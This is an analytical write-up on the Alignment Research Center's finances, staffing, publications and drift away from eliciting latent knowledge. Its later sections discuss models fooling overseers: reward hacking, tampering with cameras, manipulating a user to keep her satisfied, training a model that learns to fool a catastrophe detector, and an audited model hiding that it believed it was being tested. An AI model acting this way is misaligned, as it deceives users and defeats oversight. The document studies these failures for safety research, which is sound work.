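ARC decided to return its FTX grant. In *Funding from FTX*, it said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally. ARC set the full amount aside until it could see how the bankruptcy would develop, and said it might reconsider if something unexpected happened, such as customers and creditors recovering all their losses.

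ARC found it easy to decide to return the grant, because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially if they had used them for projects they wouldn't otherwise have started and were less likely to raise more money. In 2024 ARC announced that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

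ARC's accounts are consistent with this. ARC listed exactly $1.25 million under "other liabilities" at the end of 2022 but no longer listed it at the end of 2023. The form doesn't mention FTX, but no other known debt matches. If this was the FTX money, ARC probably never counted it as income, and the $4.5 million it reported for 2022 came from other donors.

Open Philanthropy made its second grant, also for $1.25 million, in the month FTX collapsed. The grant may have been meant to replace the lost money, but Open Philanthropy describes it only as general support that followed its March grant, and ARC didn't say which supporters it had in mind. Open Philanthropy could also have been planning the grant before the collapse. Even after setting the FTX money aside, ARC ended 2022 with net assets of $3.4 million, more than twice what it had spent that year. Losing the FTX money is therefore unlikely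 to have held back the research on latent knowledge.

### How many researchers

The tax forms count everyone who was on the payroll at any time during the year, which is a poor guide to the size of the theory team. The highest figure, 38, is for 2024, when the evaluators left in May. Names from the forms, ARC's own descriptions of its team and the dates people have given for their time there provide a better picture:

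| Year | On the payroll during the year | Known theory researchers | Theory hires and visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | Christiano and Mark Xu | First research intern |
| 2022 | 8 | Christiano and Xu | Three summer interns |
| 2023 | 28 | Christiano, Xu, Hilton, and David Matolcsi from October | Two hires, five visitors |
| 2024 | 38 | Hilton, Xu, Matolcsi, Eric Neyman and Victor Lecomte, plus Christiano until April | Three hires, about eight visitors |
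| 2025 | No figure | No complete list | No figure |
| Late 2026 | No figure | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Mike Winer and Wilson Wu | No figure |

At the end of 2021, ARC had two researchers and two people on its payroll, but they were probably not the same two, since Christiano took no salary. ARC also shared facilities and paid employees with Redwood Research that year. In 2022, it reported hiring six people for evaluations and three summer interns. With Xu, that makes ten people, at least two of whom probably weren't on the payroll.

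ARC held a hiring round in early 2022 and advertised for theorists again in June 2023. It paused hiring in January 2024, a few months before Christiano left, but reported three new full-time researchers for that year. They may have come from the 2023 round, or ARC may have resumed hiring later in the year.

The 2024 form also lists Hilton as president and Christiano as a board member who worked about 15 minutes a week. ARC wrote that it gave its executive director no raise when it promoted him from researcher. These details support the guess that Hilton took over when Christiano went into government. ARC now lists Christiano on the board in place of Hilton.

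Of the five theorists on the 2024 form, only Hilton and Lecomte are still full-time researchers at ARC; Matolcsi, Xu and Neyman no longer are. Losing three of five in two years is high turnover for any organisation, and it matters more at ARC because newcomers have to learn a body of theory that hardly anyone else works on.

Visitors and collaborators do some of the Alignment Research Center's work, so bylines are a bad way to count its staff. The center credits one recent post to the work of a group that includes Zihao Chen, George Robinson, Matolcsi, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar. None of these six is now a full-time researcher there.

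In 2026 ARC was looking for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research.

At the end of both 2022 and 2023, ARC held more than three times what it would spend on theory in the following year, though some of that money may have been for evaluations. It could probably have afforded more theorists if it had found people it wanted to hire, but the accounts can't prove that it lacked suitable candidates more than money.

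### Papers and posts

The table below counts each of ARC's research papers and substantial technical posts once, in the year it first appeared and under its main subject. A paper and the post that announces it count as one work. The table excludes the blog's job adverts, prize notices, contest announcements and recommendations of other people's writing, as well as anything METR published after it announced its departure from ARC.

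| Year | ELK | Explanations | Evaluations | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 20 |

These figures are minimums because they cover only works with a known date and subject. ARC almost certainly published a few more technical posts, especially in 2023 and 2024. Nine of the 20 works are papers, if the original ELK report counts as one.

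The two works on ELK are that report and a post from around New Year 2022 that gives counterexamples to proposals the report didn't discuss. The five works on explanations from 2022 are the paper on the presumption of independence and four posts that developed its ideas. The five works on estimation from 2026 are AlgZoo, Winer's overview and the papers on wide random networks, random products and the failed conjecture.

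The subject of ARC's blog posts changed in the same way. Of the blog's seven oldest items, one is an archived hiring page and the other six are about ELK or present their work as a way to approach it. In November 2026, none of the seven newest posts mentioned ELK in its opening lines.

The categories make the change look more sudden than it was. ARC's tax form for 2022 describes a heuristic estimator as "a potentially useful tool" for ELK, so the five works counted under explanations that year were also meant as work on ELK. Counting by purpose instead of subject would give far more than two works on ELK.

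A simple count also gives a short post the same weight as the ELK report, which set ARC's agenda for years, and it doesn't show when the work was done. The table lists no theory for 2023, although ARC came up with the no-coincidence conjecture and ran some early experiments that year.

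## What became of the latent-knowledge problem in ARC's plans

Whether ARC's later papers count as work on ELK depends on what ARC wanted them for, and its own account of that changed between 2021 and 2026:

| When | What ARC was working on | Place of ELK | Telling phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Training an honest reporter | The target | "How to tell if your eyes deceive you" (the report's subtitle) |
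| November 2022 | Explaining a model's behaviour so as to detect anomalies | Still the target, by one chosen route | "use these explanations to solve ELK" |
| October 2024 | Heuristic explanations | One application of two | "one of two central subproblems in alignment" |
| November 2025 | Beating random sampling | Background | A model that fools its overseer is "mostly out of scope for this post" |
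| 2026 | Beating random sampling | Background | The ELK report explains "our broader research agenda" |

In November 2022, ARC hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would have many uses, but it planned to make it work for eliciting latent knowledge before exploring the others. About a third of its research went into defining explanations, and another third into using them to tell whether a particular output had an abnormal cause.

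By October 2024, ARC's plans included alignment robustness alongside ELK. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* treats estimating rare outputs as part of alignment robustness. So when ARC reorganised its research around estimation in 2025, it chose a tool it had meant for alignment robustness rather than ELK. By then it had also stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), describes detecting anomalies and estimating rare outputs as "downstream tasks" that ARC had set itself to clarify what counts as a good enough explanation. An ARC researcher, speaking personally in a reply to his first post, called both applications useful as a proof of concept but "subject to revision".

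ARC also changed the reason it gives on its website for wanting explanations. In 2024 and 2025 the reason was to recognise when a new input might lead to anomalous behaviour, which is the purpose of MAD. In 2026 it is to produce "robustly aligned systems". In both versions, the next sentence refers readers to the ELK report for the broader agenda and the method. This is only weak evidence that ELK is still central, because ARC kept that sentence word for word while rewriting the text before it.

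### Anomaly detection on the back burner

Winer's plan of June 2026 has five ingredients. ELK isn't among them, and MAD is the last, marked "(Optional)". Winer thinks MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted. But nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture, and he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC's researchers try to understand why models perform well at all.

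Christiano gave a similar account that summer, with more confidence in the idea. He still believed that explanations would help developers define training goals in terms of what causes their observations. For example, they could reward a model for a camera image of a diamond only if the diamond's presence caused the image. ARC had done little on this recently because he expected "the fundamental bottleneck" to be finding explanations.

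### From an average to an answer

Success at estimation wouldn't by itself solve ELK, as one of the toy problems ARC proposed in 2022 shows. In a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, one sensor reports whether the cell at (25, 25) is alive, and another does the same for the cell at (75, 75). A glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally by one cell every four steps, takes 200 steps to get from the first sensor to the second. In the training data, whenever the sensors fire exactly 200 steps apart, a single glider has hit both. In a new run, two separate gliders might hit them with the same timing and produce identical readings.

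An estimator could calculate how often the sensors fire 200 steps apart. That doesn't help with a single run, where the readings are visible and the only question is what caused them. The estimator could also calculate how often two gliders coincide, but only if somebody first defined "two gliders" in terms of the cells, which is feasible in the Game of Life. In the SmartVault, this would mean defining "the diamond is gone" in terms of the predictor's internal state, and anyone who could do that would already have a direct translator.

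ELK therefore needs the explanation behind an estimate more than the estimate itself. Sampling can show that a regularity exists without giving any reason for it, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to be derived from a reason. To get from there to a truthful answer, ARC would have to:

1. build an estimator that works on trained networks and real data;
2. find the part of its advice that explains one regularity, such as the agreement between the cameras;
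3. split that explanation into separate mechanisms and work out which of them produced a particular output;
4. decide which mechanisms are normal, without rejecting good plans that work in a new way;
5. turn "normal" or "abnormal" into answers to the questions people want to ask.

Nearly all of ARC's recent published work is about the estimator, and most of that concerns random problems, not trained networks.

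ARC's newer idea of advice may make it harder to isolate the explanation for one regularity. In 2025 ARC still imagined searching for an explanation of a chosen behaviour. It now wants a single explanation of the whole model, built up during training, according to a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* by someone who had returned to ARC. A trillion-parameter network would have an explanation of roughly the same size, and people couldn't be expected to find the part about the diamond by reading it.

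Matching sampling also isn't a strict enough test to guarantee that an estimator notices tampering. Suppose a predictor shows a safe diamond for 99% of plans, and for one plan in a million it does so because of tampering. An average over a million samples has a typical error of

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001.

An estimator that ignored tampering would be wrong by only 0.000001, a hundredth of the sampling error, so it would easily match sampling while missing the one mechanism the owner cares about. ARC's principle requires good estimates across many contexts, some of which might expose the tampering, but a method could satisfy it without separating the honest cases from the dishonest ones.

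Splitting an explanation into mechanisms is itself difficult. It would be simple if the mechanisms were alternatives whose probabilities add up, but ARC doesn't expect real explanations to divide that way. If the method can pick out individual cases instead of whole mechanisms, it can find an acceptable reason for anything. Dividing the explanation too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose there are a billion equally common reasons why a diamond stays in view from one moment to the next. A new case that depends on only one of them is then as unusual as a one-in-a-billion case of tampering, so the method can't distinguish the two.

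Even a perfect detector would show only that something unusual had happened. ARC recognised in 2022 that this makes ELK harder than the other uses of mechanistic anomaly detection. With a deceptive model, it may be enough to flag a strange case and have people investigate. A solution to ELK has to give the right answer in strange cases, including ones where investigation wouldn't help. ARC also wanted a single reporter that could answer questions about many related things, rather than a separate alarm for each sensor.

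In a footnote to its November 2025 post, ARC sketches one way to combine estimation with anomaly detection. Let C be 1 if the catastrophe detector marks an output as catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be 1 if C is 0 for an unusual reason. ARC proposes training the model to reduce the average of max(C, A) instead of the average of C. A catastrophe that the detector misses then counts the same as one it marks. The plan assumes the detector is so robust that a model can fool it only by trying to.

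Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs lead to a catastrophe and the detector flags 90 of them, so the average of C is 0.0009. If the model learns to fool the detector every time, that average drops to zero. A perfect estimator would correctly estimate it as zero, even though all 100 inputs would still lead to a catastrophe. With a perfect A, the average of max(C, A) would stay at 0.001. But if A also flagged 1% of the harmless inputs, it would add 999 false alarms to the 100 real cases, and training would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless but unusual behaviour.

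Winer describes another route, in which the estimator uses the model's knowledge without anyone having to extract it as answers. Whenever the model learned a fact in training, the advice would record it too. If the model had discovered that some chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knew this, the estimated risk of a plan to use those chemicals would still include the damage. Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and he calls that "very loosely correct".

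This is the best argument that success at estimation would bring ELK closer, since it concerns the knowledge that people lack. However, it depends on someone having defined the harm mathematically. A definition based on the state of the atmosphere would count the damage, but one based on whether people ever complain would miss it if the model could keep them from finding out.

### A good world or a satisfied user

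Winer treats the choice of definition as a separate difficulty. He calls the distinction between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside".

Suppose an AI helps a woman choose a new city, and its score depends on how satisfied she is a year later. It could get a high score by finding her a city that suits her, or by keeping her away from anyone who might point out what she is missing.

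An honest reporter wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If she asked whether she would be happy with the move, "yes" would be truthful whether or not the AI had manipulated her. She would have to think to ask about manipulation, and the AI's training would have to reward something other than her final opinion. Winer says this requires "decoupled feedback", which roughly means judging an action in a way that the action can't affect. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train either kind of model, so better estimation wouldn't determine which kind developers get.

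He adds that MAD could help here, because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because somebody hacked the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* drew much the same distinction years earlier and warned about choosing actions for their good-looking outcomes. In 2024 ARC also expected ELK to help by giving the training objective access to what the model knew. So the ingredient that Winer marks as optional may be the best tool ARC has thought of for achieving one that he considers necessary.

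### Reduced or set aside

ARC can be seen as having reduced ELK to a more basic problem, which means showing that anyone who can solve the more basic problem can also solve ELK. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC wrote that if finding explanations turned out to be the only step that failed, it would have "reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem".

ARC had a good reason to concentrate on finding explanations. Its methods for doing so failed in certain examples where gradient descent also seemed unable to learn a direct translator, even from correct labels. If that is true in general, every approach to ELK will meet the same obstacle, and work on explanations is also work on ELK. ARC also thought existing models were too weak to provide hard cases of ELK, though they did provide hard anomaly detection problems. Christiano's priorities in 2026 fit this reading well.

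The other interpretation is that ARC set ELK aside. The claimed reduction depended on a condition that ARC hasn't met. ARC also hasn't solved the problem of using explanations to judge a single output, which has gone from a third of its research to a low priority. It now judges its methods by how accurately they estimate averages, and that accuracy can improve without any progress on judging single outputs.

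ARC has probably set ELK aside, apparently because it hasn't reduced the problem to one of explaining neural networks. That reduction would need an argument that explanations are enough to solve ELK, and Winer's account suggests that ARC doesn't have one. ARC may well return to ELK if it learns to explain trained networks. In 2022 it was more confident that honesty and explanation are connected than that MAD was the right way to connect them, and it expected to stay interested in the connection even if MAD proved unworkable.

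### Latent knowledge outside ARC

Other researchers have kept working on eliciting latent knowledge. They mostly study existing models and judge a method by how often it works, not by ARC's worst-case standard.

One of the most direct attempts comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes the original model's internal state in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct that state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

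The researchers used this method to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their case studies with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them.

The design closely resembles the most popular idea among the prizewinners in ARC's 2022 contest. ARC's objection about hidden codes applies here too, because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in all three models they tested. This is good evidence that the method is useful now, but it doesn't rule out the kind of failure ARC worries about, a hidden code in a later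 model.

Other experiments test whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) altered the internal activity of Qwen 32B, an open model, to insert a concept into its earlier context. The model denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the change, and these signs weakened towards the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. The model was still far from reliable at naming the concept. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was inserted, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect answers if all nine were equally likely.

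In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated experiments of this type on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". He concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. This weakens the case that models can examine their own states, but a model could still contain information that it doesn't report. Unlike in ELK, the researchers in these experiments already know the right answer.

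*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes something closer to ARC's reporter. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train one AI on a large collection of experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions such as whether the second has a hidden objective. Part of the training would use tasks with verified answers. The system would also have to turn each question into something testable and support its answer with data. That should make its answers easier to trust than a bare "yes" or "no", but people may have no such test for ARC's hardest cases.

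Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards work they can test soon. In 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for work whose progress it could measure empirically. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of the Anthropic team's priorities is to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. This has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
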